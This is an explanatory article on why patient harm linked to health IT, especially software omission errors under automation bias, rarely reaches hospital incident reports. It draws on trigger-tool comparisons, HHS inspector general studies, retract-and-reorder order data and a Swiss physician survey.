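# Under-reporting of harm from health IT, and why omission errors are the least visible

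## What are incident reports, automation bias and omission errors?

An incident report is an account of a safety problem that a member of staff chooses to file. Hospitals rely on these reports to learn where care goes wrong and to find problems with their software. Sometimes the software fails to flag a problem, and a clinician who relies on it to do so misses the problem too. Researchers call this reliance automation bias and the miss an omission error, which leaves staff with very little to report.

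A hypothetical patient has been taking amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat, for a little over a year. Amiodarone often makes the thyroid gland underactive and less often makes it overactive, so her hospital wants her to have a thyroid blood test every year. Her doctor relies on the electronic record to track the date. The record should show a reminder when a patient has spent a year on the drug without a thyroid test. At this visit the thyroid reminder does not appear, and the screen looks just as it would if the test were up to date. The doctor deals with the other reminders, renews the prescription and moves on to the next patient.

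Over the following months the patient grows tired and gains weight, which she attributes to her age. Another doctor tests her thyroid, finds it underactive and treats it, regarding this as a familiar side effect of amiodarone. The first doctor never hears about it. Neither doctor files a report, and the reminder keeps failing for other patients.

The patient and the two doctors are illustrative, but the fault is real. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes a thyroid reminder at a Boston hospital that stopped appearing for new amiodarone patients after the drug's internal code changed.

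### The software and the reports

Health IT is software that staff use in care, such as electronic records and electronic prescribing. The thyroid reminder belongs to clinical decision support (CDS), the part of health IT that gives clinicians alerts, reminders or recommendations about a particular patient. Clinicians now commonly use CDS inside the electronic record (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020, *An overview of clinical decision support systems*), so they encounter it in the middle of other work. Much of CDS is simple, like the rule behind the thyroid reminder, which checks for a drug, a length of time and a missing test result. Other tools use models that learn from data, and some of the newest use language models.

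Reporting systems can be voluntary or mandatory, but even in a mandatory system a person has to decide that something worth reporting has happened. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) describes staff accounts as the core data of many such systems, sometimes supplemented by a little local fact-finding. It warns that the stated cause of an incident is then often just the opinion of people who were there. An incident report is best read as a record of what somebody noticed and how that person explained it.

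Staff can report much more than injuries. The World Health Organization defines an incident as any departure from usual care that harms a patient or puts one at risk, and its definition includes hazards. The Military Health System's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), a glossary entry from the United States, also includes unsafe conditions. Under either definition, the broken thyroid reminder was reportable from the day it broke, before any patient had missed a test.

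An adverse event is harm to a patient that comes from care, or from a lack of care, and not from the underlying illness. The Institute of Medicine's *Patient Safety* (2004) explicitly includes acts of omission in the definition, so a test that nobody ordered can cause an adverse event just as a wrong dose can. The amiodarone patient's case fits this definition. A yearly blood test would not have stopped the drug from affecting her thyroid, but it would have spared her months of untreated illness. PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from a US government patient safety site, calls this an "ameliorable" adverse event, meaning one that better care could not have prevented but could have made much less severe. Much of the harm from missed monitoring is probably of this sort, and it is easy to mistake for bad luck.

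PSNet defines a near miss as an error that did no harm, either because someone caught it or because the patient was lucky. The World Health Organization and the Military Health System use a narrower definition, in which the error must never have reached the patient. If the amiodarone patient's thyroid had stayed healthy through her year without a test, PSNet would call that a near miss, but the World Health Organization would call it a "no harm incident" because the lapse in care reached her. The wider definition suits software faults better, because a reminder that fails to appear has usually affected a patient's care by the time anyone could catch it. Counts of near misses from two hospitals may differ simply because the hospitals define the term differently.

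### Automation bias

Automation bias means relying on automated output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In the standard wording, from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) adopt this wording in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. The idea began in aviation research, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, and researchers later documented the same bias in clinical decision support.

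The "bias" in automation bias is a habit of relying on software, not prejudice. That reliance is often sensible. Hospitals buy decision support so that doctors don't have to remember every test date. In a prescribing experiment with medical students, Lyell and colleagues found that correct alerts helped the students avoid a large share of errors. The habit does harm when the software is wrong, because the doctor has stopped checking.

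Software can be right or wrong, and the clinician can go along with it or depart from it, which gives four combinations.

| | Clinician goes along with the software | Clinician departs from the software |
|---|---|---|
| **Software is right** | The clinician heeds a correct alert, or rightly takes no action when there is no alert. | The clinician overrides a correct alert, or sees a problem where there is none. |
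| **Software is wrong** | Omission error: the software does not flag a problem and the clinician misses it. Commission error: the software gives wrong advice and the clinician follows it. | The clinician finds the problem unaided, or rejects the wrong advice. |

Omission and commission errors share a box because in both the software is wrong and the clinician goes along with it. An omission error follows a missing prompt, and a commission error follows bad advice. Going along with bad advice usually means making a decision, such as cancelling a drug, but a clinician can go along with a missing prompt without deciding anything. The doctor in the amiodarone case carried on with the visit without weighing up the missing reminder.

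Researchers do not all label the top right-hand box the same way. Lyell and colleagues scored an omission error whenever a participant failed to detect a real prescribing error, including when the participant saw a correct alert and overrode it. Someone who overrides a correct alert has trusted the software too little. Under the narrower meaning in the table, a missed problem can be an omission error only if the software did not flag it, so overriding a correct alert does not count. Anyone who compares error rates across studies has to check which meaning the researchers used.

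A related term is automation complacency. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* uses "automation bias" for clinicians accepting a system's guidance and no longer looking for evidence to confirm it. It uses "complacency" for people being worst at catching errors when a system has generally been reliable and they are busy with several tasks. The two are hard to distinguish when the software gives no output, because the clinician has no guidance to accept and simply does not look. Lyell and colleagues count such misses as evidence of automation bias.

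The same terms are used for newer tools, with little change in meaning. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes an omission error as a psychologist's failure to act because the AI did not prompt them to. Many people suspect that fluent, confident language models make automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly.

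### Three things called "omission"

People who work on patient safety use the word "omission" for three different things, and this confusion affects any attempt to count omissions.

The software may give no alert when it should have given one, which software specialists often call a false negative. If there is also no sign that anything is wrong, this is a silent failure. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) collects cases of both false-negative and false-positive alerts. The clinician may miss a problem that the software did not flag, which is the omission error in the table. The patient may also go without care that she needed. PSNet uses this last meaning when it defines an error of omission as "failing to do the right thing".

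In the amiodarone case, the reminder did not appear, the doctor did not notice that a test was due, and the patient did not get one. These events don't always occur together. A doctor who keeps her own list of test dates will order the test whether or not the reminder works, so a silent failure need not lead to an omission error. A doctor can also miss a danger when the software is working as its designers intended. If nobody wrote a rule for a certain dangerous combination of drugs, a doctor who assumes that the software checks for it can miss the danger.

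The distinction most likely to confuse people is between an omission by the clinician and an omission in the patient's care. Suppose a doctor prescribes a drug that is dangerous for a particular patient, and no alert appears. With respect to the software, she has made an omission error, because she missed a problem it did not flag. In PSNet's terms, she has made an error of commission, because she did something wrong. Now suppose a false alert stops her from prescribing a drug the patient needs. That is a commission error with respect to the software, but the patient goes without care. Lyell and colleagues' experiment followed this pattern. The omission errors were mostly harmful prescriptions that went through, and the commission errors were safe medicines that participants left out because of a false alert. A hospital that searched its incident reports for care not given would therefore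 find some commission errors and miss many omission errors.

### When a miss counts as automation bias

Automation bias is a possible explanation for an omission error. The explanation is correct in a given case only if the clinician would have caught the problem without the software.

In a clinic with no reminders, the doctor in the amiodarone case might have kept a list and ordered the test on time. If so, relying on the software caused the miss. She may equally have forgotten the test anyway, in which case she lacked a reminder that could have caught her lapse, but relying on the software had not made her less vigilant. The patient suffers the same harm either way, but the remedies differ. Repairing the reminder helps both kinds of doctor, while teaching doctors to check for themselves when the software is silent is aimed at the first kind.

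An overdue thyroid test is weak evidence that a doctor was relying on a reminder, because gaps in thyroid monitoring are common. *Thyroid Monitoring and Amiodarone-Induced Thyroid Disease in Australian General Practice*, a cohort study, found that patients on amiodarone had fewer tests on average than guidelines recommend, and that some had none on record. Those guidelines recommend a test every six months, which is stricter than the Boston hospital's yearly rule.

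Experiments avoid this difficulty by including a condition with no software. Lyell and colleagues had each participant prescribe with correct alerts, with wrong or missing alerts, and with no alerts. In the last condition, they told participants that nothing was checking for errors and advised them to use the drug reference, so participants knew they had to find errors themselves. With the faulty software, participants had reason to think that the software was also checking, although the researchers had warned them that it was occasionally wrong. If people miss more problems with the faulty software than with none, automation bias can explain the extra misses, but not those that happen with no software. In a real clinic, there is no such comparison for a single visit, and the doctor herself may not know what she would have done without the software.

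### From an error to a usable report

For an omission error to teach a hospital anything about its software through incident reports, five things have to happen.

1. Someone notices that something went wrong. In the amiodarone case this means noticing a test that nobody ordered.

2. That person sees it as an incident. The second doctor did notice that the patient was ill. But the World Health Organization has a separate category, the adverse reaction, for harm that nobody could have prevented and that follows from a justified treatment after staff did everything correctly. Thyroid trouble on amiodarone looks like a textbook example until somebody checks the date of the last test.

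3. Someone connects the incident with the software. Anyone who does check the date will most naturally conclude that a doctor forgot. To suspect the reminder, one has to know that there should have been a reminder.

4. Someone files a report. Sharek (2012), in *The Emergence of the Trigger Tool as the Premier Measurement Strategy*, gives several reasons why staff hold back: reports are voluntary, they take time, and staff often expect punishment to follow. He adds that nurses are far more likely than physicians to complete them, which is unfortunate here, since ordering a test is often a physician's job. Knowing about a fault does not guarantee a report either. Wright and colleagues were surprised to find that users often knew about malfunctions of which the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware.

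5. Someone classifies the report as an IT problem. A report of an overdue thyroid test could just as well go under medication or laboratory tests. The World Health Organization lists poor classification among the recurring weaknesses of reporting systems, because the categories often do not let analysts group reports in a way that reliably brings out faults in the system.

The losses along this path leave the hospital with different evidence. If nobody notices the missed test, or nobody files a report, the database contains nothing. If the reporter mentioned the reminder but the report went into the wrong category, an analyst can still find the problem by rereading the text. But if the reporter never suspected the reminder, the database contains only a report that a doctor forgot a test, and rereading it will not reveal the software's role.

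## What share of patient harm reaches an incident report, and where is the rest lost?

A hospital cannot tell from its incident reports alone how much harm went unreported. That requires a second, more thorough count of harm to the same patients, usually made by reviewing their medical records. The capture rate is the share of events in that count that also appear in incident reports. In most hospital studies that have compared the two, the capture rate was below 10%.

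### How record review finds harm

The most direct method of finding patient harm is to have doctors or nurses read each patient's whole record. Reviewers in the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined American hospital patients in the 1980s, worked this way, but it takes too much work to be a routine check. In 2003 the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American hospital safety organisation, developed a quicker method called the Global Trigger Tool. A trigger is a clue in the record that something may have gone wrong. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater...* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) describes the procedure.

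1. The hospital takes a sample of closed records, from patients whose stay is over.

2. Two or three trained employees, usually nurses and pharmacists, check each record for triggers. They look at discharge codes and summaries, medications, laboratory results, operation records and staff notes. An order to stop a drug, an abnormal test result or an antidote can each be a trigger.

3. When the reviewers find a trigger, they read further to decide whether care harmed the patient. The trigger alone proves nothing, since a doctor may stop a drug simply because the patient has recovered.

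4. They grade the severity of any harm, from temporary harm that needed treatment up to death.

5. A physician examines the findings and signs them off.

Suppose a nurse gives naloxone, the antidote to opioid painkillers, to a patient who has become too drowsy to breathe properly. She records the dose, as nurses do for every drug they give, but she may regard the episode as routine and file no incident report. A reviewer who finds the naloxone entry months later will still ask why the patient needed it. The method relies on notes that staff make anyway, so it does not depend on whether they recognised an incident, had time to report it or feared the consequences. The reviewer also sees the record of the whole stay, whereas most of the staff saw only a few shifts.

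Trigger tools are better at finding harm than at finding its causes. If the amiodarone patient had been admitted to hospital with her underactive thyroid, the abnormal blood result could have served as a trigger, and a reviewer would probably have recorded harm from a drug. But nothing in the procedure would have led the reviewer to ask about a missing reminder. She was never admitted, so a review of hospital stays would not have included her.

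### What the comparisons found

Classen and colleagues applied the tool to 795 records from three large American teaching hospitals. The patients were adults admitted in October 2004 who stayed for more than a day. For the same patients, they collected the hospitals' voluntary reports and ran the Patient Safety Indicators, a set of automated checks that a US government agency designed to detect harm from discharge codes.

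The three methods together found 393 adverse events. The trigger tool accounted for 354, the automated indicators for 35 and voluntary reports for 4. Staff had reported about 1% of the known events, and at one of the three hospitals they had reported none. The researchers chose these hospitals partly because they had outside funding for safety research and ran programs to improve incident detection, so one might expect their staff to report more than most.

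The study's findings call for some caution because the Institute for Healthcare Improvement developed the tool, paid for part of the study and had ties to all its authors. *Comparing rates of adverse events detected in incident reporting and the Global Trigger Tool* (Hibbert, Molloy and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence. It is a systematic review of 14 other studies from six countries, in which reviewers examined 22,589 records with some version of the tool and found 7,166 adverse events. On average across the studies, 7.0% of the events found with the tool also appeared in incident reports. The median was 3.9%, and 12 of the 14 studies had a figure below 10%.

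The studies' figures range from 0% to 37.4%, but the extremes come from unusual settings. The 0% comes from a Danish study of patients who died or moved unexpectedly to intensive care. Its reviewers counted only life-threatening and fatal drug events, and found ten. The 37.4% comes from psychiatric wards in the United States, and the next highest figure is 14%. Without the psychiatric study, the average falls to 4.7%, so about 4% or 5% is a better guide for an ordinary ward than 7%.

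Most of the evidence suggests that even the worst events often go unreported. Classen and colleagues saw no sign that voluntary reports were better at picking up severe events, and none of the four reported events was among the eight deaths in their count. The psychiatric study is more encouraging, since staff there had reported 53% of the events that caused moderate to severe harm.

### "Captured" does not mean "reported"

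The most recent national figures for the United States suggest a capture rate several times higher than in most of the studies Hibbert and colleagues collected. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025 by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), reports that hospitals failed to capture about half of the harm that reviewers found.

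The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) took a nationally representative sample of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harm events in their medical records. OIG then asked the hospitals whether they had captured each event and what they did about it. Hospitals answered for 266 events and had captured 94 of them, or 35%, according to a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

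Hospitals did not capture 49% of the patient harm events, and HHS OIG could not determine whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals therefore missed between 49% and 65% of the events. They were answering in 2023 about events from 2018, which may explain some of the uncertainty.

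HHS OIG's earlier study, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), found far worse results. It used a similar sample of Medicare patients, discharged in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the records, the nurses with a modified version of the Global Trigger Tool, and physicians then judged the suspicious cases. Hospitals had captured 40 of the 293 events on which they supplied information, missing 86%. Of the 18 events that ended in permanent disability or death, staff had reported 2.

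HHS OIG interprets the fall from 86% to 49% as a sign of improvement. Hospitals probably know about more of the harm they cause than they did in 2008, but the fall doesn't show that their staff report more of it, because the two studies count different things as "captured".

In 2012 HHS OIG asked about incident reporting systems. It interpreted these broadly, accepting infection logs and safety committee minutes as supporting evidence, but staff had reported all 40 events. In 2025 it asked about "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", which includes methods that don't require anyone to file a report. According to Fierce Healthcare, the most common were medical record review, which had flagged 54% of the 94 captured events, and real-time patient monitoring, which had flagged 40%. If a hospital's own auditors find an infection in a patient's chart, the event counts as captured even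 if nobody on the ward reported it.

Neither percentage shows how many events staff reported, and subtracting them from 100 doesn't either, because a hospital may learn of the same event by more than one route. Every system the hospitals had, including their own record reviews, missed the 49%. At least that share therefore went unreported, and the true share is probably a good deal higher, so TechTarget's headline, *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, is misleading.

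In the 2025 study, hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary ones, and they were more likely to miss harm from surgery and other procedures than other kinds of harm.

### Noticing and filing

All these studies compare the harm that occurred with the reports that were filed, so they cannot show whether staff failed to notice the harm or noticed it and didn't report it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, measured the step in between, whether staff noticed.

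Reviewers audited 3,291 patient records from two large teaching hospitals in Sydney for prescribing errors and looked in the same records for evidence that staff had detected them. The researchers then checked which errors had an incident report. The reviewers found 12,567 prescribing errors and classed 539 as clinically important, meaning likely to harm a patient. For every 1,000 clinically important errors, staff had detected 218.9 and reported 13.0.

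Staff noticed 118 of the 539 errors (about 22%) and reported 7 of those (about 6%), so they reported 1.3% of all the errors.

Staff failed to notice 421 errors, and they noticed another 111 but didn't report them. The share lost was larger at the reporting step, though, because staff left 94% of the errors they noticed unreported, compared with the 78% of all errors that they missed. The shares are the more useful comparison for a hospital deciding what to fix. If staff had reported every error they noticed, the hospitals would have had 118 reports. If staff had noticed every error but reported them at the same rate as before, there would have been about 32. Either improvement alone would have left most of the errors unreported.

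The split between errors lost because staff didn't notice them and errors lost because staff didn't file a report is less certain than the overall rate. According to Medical Xpress' *Medication error reporting not indicative of patient safety* (2015), a news release from the researchers' university, staff may have detected some errors without leaving any trace in the record. If so, staff missed fewer errors than the figures suggest and left even more of those they noticed unreported. The filing rate is also based on only seven reports, which would be compatible with a true rate of 3% or 12%.

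*Paediatric medication incident reporting* (Li, Badgery-Parker and colleagues, 2024), a larger study of two Australian children's hospitals, used the same approach and found much the same pattern for errors that could have done serious harm. It also looked separately at 40 errors that had harmed a child. The table gives the results of both studies. The two percentages are calculated on the assumption that staff had noticed every reported error.

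| Prescribing errors | Found by reviewers | Noticed by staff | Reported | Share noticed | Share of noticed errors that staff reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney teaching hospitals, clinically important | 539 | 118 | 7 | 22% | 6% |
| Children's hospitals, potentially serious | 2,224 | 580 | 25 | 26% | 4% |
| Children's hospitals, actual harm | 40 | 7 | 4 | 18% | 57% |

The bottom row reverses the pattern. Staff noticed fewer than one in five of the errors that harmed a child, but they reported 57% of those they noticed. That figure is weak evidence because it rests on only seven errors, but it is plausible. A pharmacist who catches a wrong dose before it does any damage can correct it and may see nothing left to report, whereas harm to a child is harder to ignore. For errors that do no harm, the main obstacle seems to be getting staff to file a report, while for harmful errors it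 may be getting staff to notice them. Li and colleagues conclude that failure to detect errors is likely to be a significant reason for low reporting.

In two studies, observers recorded errors in giving drugs, as opposed to prescribing them, and none of those errors had an incident report. Westbrook and colleagues' observers watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses and saw at least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, in 27.4% of them, not counting procedural lapses such as failing to check the patient's identity. According to Medical Xpress, about one dose in ten involved an error that could have caused harm. In the children's hospitals, Li and colleagues' observers recorded 144 administration errors that harmed a patient.

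Losses on this scale make it risky to compare hospitals by their number of reports. Of Westbrook and colleagues' two hospitals, the one with more incident reports had the lower rate of prescribing errors. In the children's hospitals, staff at one noticed a larger share of errors than staff at the other, but the two had similar reporting rates. A high count may therefore reflect staff who notice and report more, and a low count doesn't prove that a hospital is safe, though two pairs of hospitals are too few to establish that more reports generally mean safer care.

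### Why staff do not file

In 2012, the HHS inspector general asked hospital administrators why each unreported event had not been reported. In 62% of all cases, they thought staff probably had not seen the event as reportable. In another 25%, staff usually reported that kind of event but had not done so this time.

Administrators gave many reasons for the larger group, and none dominated. In 12% of all events there was no apparent error, in another 12% the harm was an expected outcome or side effect, and in 11% the harm was slight or staff had corrected it. Other events seemed too common to report, or caused symptoms only after the patient had gone home. Several of these reasons reflect a belief that incident reports are for mistakes and that harm without an obvious mistake is a normal part of medicine.

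Hospitals gave similar answers in the 2025 study. According to TechTarget, staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46% of missed events, could not tell it apart from the patient's underlying disease in 20%, and had no standard practice of recording that kind of event in 16% (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). Hospitals said their systems should have picked up only 8% of the missed events, and another 4% came to light too late, after discharge. Definitions of harm varied so much between hospitals that staff at one might have to report an event that staff at another could ignore.

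A weakness of these explanations is that they come from hospital administrators, not from the staff who stayed silent. An administrator looking at a two-year-old case can say whether staff tend to report that kind of event, but can only guess what a particular nurse was thinking. Administrators are also poorly placed to know whether staff were afraid, and may be reluctant to say so if they do know. Sharek lists fear of punishment and lack of time among the main deterrents to reporting. Neither study lists fear among its reasons, but for the 25% of events that staff would normally have reported, the administrators did suspect that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report the event.

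Sharek and the HHS inspector general are probably each right about some staff. Some do not see the event as an incident, and others do but decide not to report it. More time and less blame would help only with the second group. The inspector general calculated that if staff had reported every event of the kinds they commonly report, the capture rate in 2012 would have risen from 14% to 38%, and most of the harm would still have gone unreported.

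A wider definition of harm could bring some of the missing events into incident reports. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on a common list of types of harm, so that hospitals would stop treating familiar complications as outside the reporting system. Administrators in the earlier study had told staff to report any harm, but conceded that staff were often confused about what counted. A clear list would help a nurse decide whether a problem she has noticed is harm, but it would do little to get errors reported when staff don't notice them, as apparently happened with the 421 prescribing errors in Sydney.

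### Objections to the comparison

Trigger tools miss events too. Reviewers read only what staff wrote down, so they can't find harm that left no mark in the record. In Classen and colleagues' study, the counts from the three methods add up to exactly 393, the total number of events found. Either no two methods found the same event, or the researchers credited each event to only one method. If there was no overlap, the trigger tool missed all four events that staff had reported and half of the eight deaths.

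Three studies in Hibbert and colleagues' review checked which reported events the tool had missed. In one, on a cancer ward, the tool found 79 adverse events, of which incident reports contained 2 (2.5%). But staff had reported 21 adverse events in all, including 19 that the tool had missed, so they had reported 21% of the 98 known events. Adding the missed events produces smaller increases in the other two studies, from 2% to 4% and from 14% to 16%.

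A capture rate measured against a trigger tool can therefore understate what reports contribute, sometimes badly, and relying on the tool alone would be a mistake. Even on the cancer ward, however, staff had left about four-fifths of the known events unreported, and the true share reported would be lower still if both methods missed some harm. The errors that observers saw in Sydney as nurses gave out drugs suggest that both methods miss a lot.

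Reviewers' judgement is a harder problem, because they must decide, for example, whether a patient's bleeding came from her illness or her treatment. Only two of the 14 studies measured how well reviewers agreed, and only one published the result. In that study, the two first-stage reviewers reached a kappa of 0.58, which is moderate agreement at best (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement between the first and second stages was better, at 0.89. Fewer than half of the studies used the recommended team of two first-stage reviewers and one physician.

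Definitions also differed. Four studies used the tool's standard definition, an unintended physical injury to which medical care contributed, while five used one that explicitly covers harm from *not* using a drug, test or treatment. Reviewers using the second definition have a clearer reason to count harm to a patient who went without a test she needed. Such differences help explain why adverse event rates across the 14 studies ranged from 7 to 203 per 100 admissions, although some of the highest rates came from intensive care, where more harm is expected.

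All this is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how much harm hospitals cause, but a much weaker reason to doubt that most harm goes unreported. If staff had really reported half of all harm, a median capture rate of 3.9% would mean that reviewers were wrong about more than nine in ten of the events they counted. At one of the hospitals Classen and colleagues studied, a separate local team made a fuller review of everything on file about the same patients. Compared with that review, the trigger tool correctly identified 94.9% of the patients who suffered an adverse event, with no false positives, while voluntary reports identified none of those patients.

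Critics correctly object that these methods count harm that nobody could have prevented. Classen and colleagues deliberately did not judge preventability, on the view that all adverse events may ultimately be preventable. Not every clinician would share this optimism, and a nurse who does not report an unavoidable side effect has arguably done nothing wrong.

According to HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals*, nearly half of the harm events from October 2008 were preventable. If the share was half, and all 40 of the events that staff reported were preventable, the capture rate for preventable harm was about 27%, compared with 14% for all harm. The true figure is likely to be lower, since staff surely reported some unavoidable harm too.

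The objection is stronger against the 2025 figures. HHS OIG judged 43% of the 2018 events preventable, and if all 94 captured events were among those, hospitals would have captured most of the preventable harm. That is unlikely, because record reviews and infection logs include harm whether or not anyone could have avoided it, but the figures alone do not rule it out. The studies of prescribing errors avoid this problem because they count errors, which are avoidable by definition. Westbrook and colleagues found reports for 1.3% of the important errors.

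The last objection is that hospitals set up incident reporting to learn from incidents, so criticizing it for incomplete counts misses the point. Hibbert and colleagues largely agree. They consider reports useful for finding rare, serious and new kinds of incident and for understanding what contributed to them, but unsuitable for measuring how safe a hospital is. The administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed in 2012 similarly relied on reports they knew were incomplete, because first-hand accounts contain details that no other source has.

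A hospital can still learn from incident reports when most harm goes unreported, because one good report of a fault, such as a broken thyroid reminder, can be enough. If a fault harmed fifty patients, and each case had an independent 4% chance of leading to a report, the chance of at least one report would be about 87%.

Cases of the same kind tend to go unreported for the same reason, so their chances of being reported are not independent. If every doctor mistakes a certain kind of harm for the patient's illness, the fiftieth case is no more likely to be reported than the first. In the 2012 study, staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events connected with catheters. Catheters cause infections and other harm so routinely that staff may have stopped seeing such harm as an incident. Administrators worried that this pattern of reporting draws money and attention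 towards falls, which happen at a definite moment, and away from problems such as blood clots, which develop over days.

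## How much harm from health IT goes unreported?

The hospital studies that compared incident reports with medical records did not separate harm in which software played a part from other harm, so their capture rates are only a rough guide to health IT. More direct evidence comes from ordering data from American hospitals, which show how often clinicians enter an order for the wrong patient, and from a survey of Swiss physicians about incidents involving the electronic record. Both suggest that staff do not report most of the software problems they notice, but neither measures harm.

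### Orders for the wrong patient

A doctor working on several patients' records can easily order a scan for the wrong person. If she realises at once, she cancels the order and re-enters it for the right patient. She will probably not file an incident report, but the ordering software logs what she did and when. Jason Adelman, a patient safety researcher at Columbia University, used such logs to develop the retract-and-reorder measure, an automated search for orders that are cancelled and then re-entered for a different patient. *Automated Retract-and-Reorder Measures to Improve Medication Safety*, a summary from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes the sequence.

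1. A clinician places an order for one patient.

2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.

3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain that an order a clinician quickly takes back was probably a mistake, and that what the clinician changes when re-entering it indicates what the mistake was.

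A match is not always an error, because a doctor may cancel a duplicate order for one patient and then happen to place the same order for another. To find out how often a match was a real error, researchers telephoned clinicians at an academic medical centre soon after the event. Adelman reports in *Diagnostic Error Measures* that the search found 6,885 matches in the centre's orders for 2009, and that 76.2% of the matches covered by the calls were confirmed as errors. Applying that share to the whole year gives an estimated 5,246 wrong-patient orders, or about 14 a day. By this estimate, one in six clinicians had placed an order for the wrong patient, and one in 37 admitted patients had an order intended for someone else.

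The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The researchers called 236 clinicians and confirmed 170 errors, which is 72%, but the published rate of 76.2% would fit 170 out of 223. Perhaps 13 calls gave no usable answer, though Adelman's slides do not explain the difference. Using 72% would lower the estimate to about 4,960, which hardly matters here.

The number of errors the search misses is a larger uncertainty. The telephone calls could only show whether a signal was a real mistake, and many mistakes produce no signal. For example, the doctor may take twenty minutes to notice the error, a pharmacist may spot it first, or nobody may spot it. The centre therefore probably had more wrong-patient orders than estimated.

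Very few wrong-patient orders appear in voluntary reports. Adelman told AHRQ that staff at NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system, had reported about six a year before the measure was introduced, and that the measure then identified 10,000 in a year. Other hospitals seem to have had the same problem. Adelman's *Develop and Validate Health IT Safety Measures to Capture Violations* cites an estimate from a national database of voluntary reports of a mean of nine wrong-patient electronic orders per hospital per year.

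The figure of 10,000 may include some false signals. Spector and colleagues counted 11,537 wrong-patient signals among 21.4 million orders in their health system in 2018, using a looser limit of 30 minutes. If only 76% of those signals were real errors, the total would be about 8,800, still more than a thousand for every voluntary report.

This ratio does not show what share of harm gets reported, because the search detects only near misses, which are orders that the person who placed them cancelled within minutes. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not capture errors that reach the patient and cause harm. A doctor who corrects her own slip before anyone acts on it may reasonably think that there is nothing to report. The six reports also may not all be among the 10,000 errors, since some may describe orders that staff carried out on the wrong patient, which the search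 cannot detect.

Spector and colleagues cite an estimate that near misses are up to 100 times as common as errors that reach the patient. If that held for wrong-patient orders, 10,000 near misses would imply at least 100 orders a year that reached the wrong patient. Six reports would then cover at most 6% of them, even if every report concerned such an order. The estimate is general and may not fit this kind of error, but 6% is close to the usual capture rates for hospital harm and far higher than one in 1,700.

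The near misses are still useful, partly because they are numerous enough to study. When researchers interviewed clinicians shortly after they had placed orders for the wrong patient, interruptions accounted for 80.6% of cases and clicking on a neighbouring name in a list for only 10.6%, although focus groups and surveys had suggested that such misclicks were the cause. A randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders found that allowing only one patient's record on screen at a time did not reduce these errors. US government guidance had recommended that restriction on the basis of expert opinion. The trial counted errors with the retract-and-reorder measure, and could not have been run with only six reports a year.

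The same search can find other mistakes if it looks for orders cancelled and re-entered for the same patient with another detail changed. In the 2018 data, clinicians re-entered a cancelled drug order with a different dose 20,153 times, a different frequency 12,353 times and a different route, such as by mouth instead of into a vein, 5,556 times. Adelman reports that interviews confirmed between 77% and 87% of the signals for these three kinds of error. The rest included sensible changes of plan, such as when a new laboratory result arrived after the first order.

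All these searches depend on a clinician placing an order and then retracting it. If a doctor does not order a thyroid test because no reminder appeared, there is no order to retract, so the searches cannot detect the omission.

### What Swiss physicians noticed

A survey can cover a wider range of problems, including some that reached patients. Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, surveyed members of a Swiss physicians' association in December 2024. They asked physicians whether, in the previous four weeks, they had had an incident while working in the electronic record that they thought posed a risk to patient safety. Of the 1,933 physicians who completed the survey, 398 said yes.

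The paper gives this as 23.9%, but 398 is 20.6% of 1,933. The higher percentage would be correct if about 1,665 physicians answered the question. The paper does not state that number, but it is plausible because respondents skipped other questions. *EMR usability and patient safety* (Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues, 2025), the main paper on the same survey, gives an age for only 1,754 respondents and a gender for 1,742.

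Physicians told colleagues and supervisors about incidents more often than they used formal channels. Of the 398 who had an incident, 41.0% had told a colleague and 34.7% a supervisor, while 32.2% had used an incident reporting system and 25.6% had told the IT department or the software's vendor. Almost half (49.7%) had used neither formal channel, and 17.6% had told nobody.

"Formally reported" is a generous description because it includes a call to the IT department. About 68% of the physicians had not used an incident reporting system. The figures imply that about 18% had told IT or the vendor without filing an incident report, so a hospital that looked only at its incident reports would have missed what they reported.

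Even so, a reporting rate of 32% is far higher than the rate in Sydney, where staff filed incident reports for about 6% of the clinically important prescribing errors they noticed. Swiss physicians may report more, but the methods probably explain much of the difference. The Sydney figure comes from patient records and filed reports, whereas the Swiss researchers relied on what physicians remembered and said they had done. An incident that seemed serious enough to report is also easier to remember a few weeks later.

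Only 9.5% of the 20,245 physicians invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in safety or more annoyed with their software than the rest. Schwappach and colleagues could not verify that the software had contributed to an incident, and many descriptions did not say whether the patient came to harm. The survey is better evidence about what physicians do after noticing a problem than about how often problems occur.

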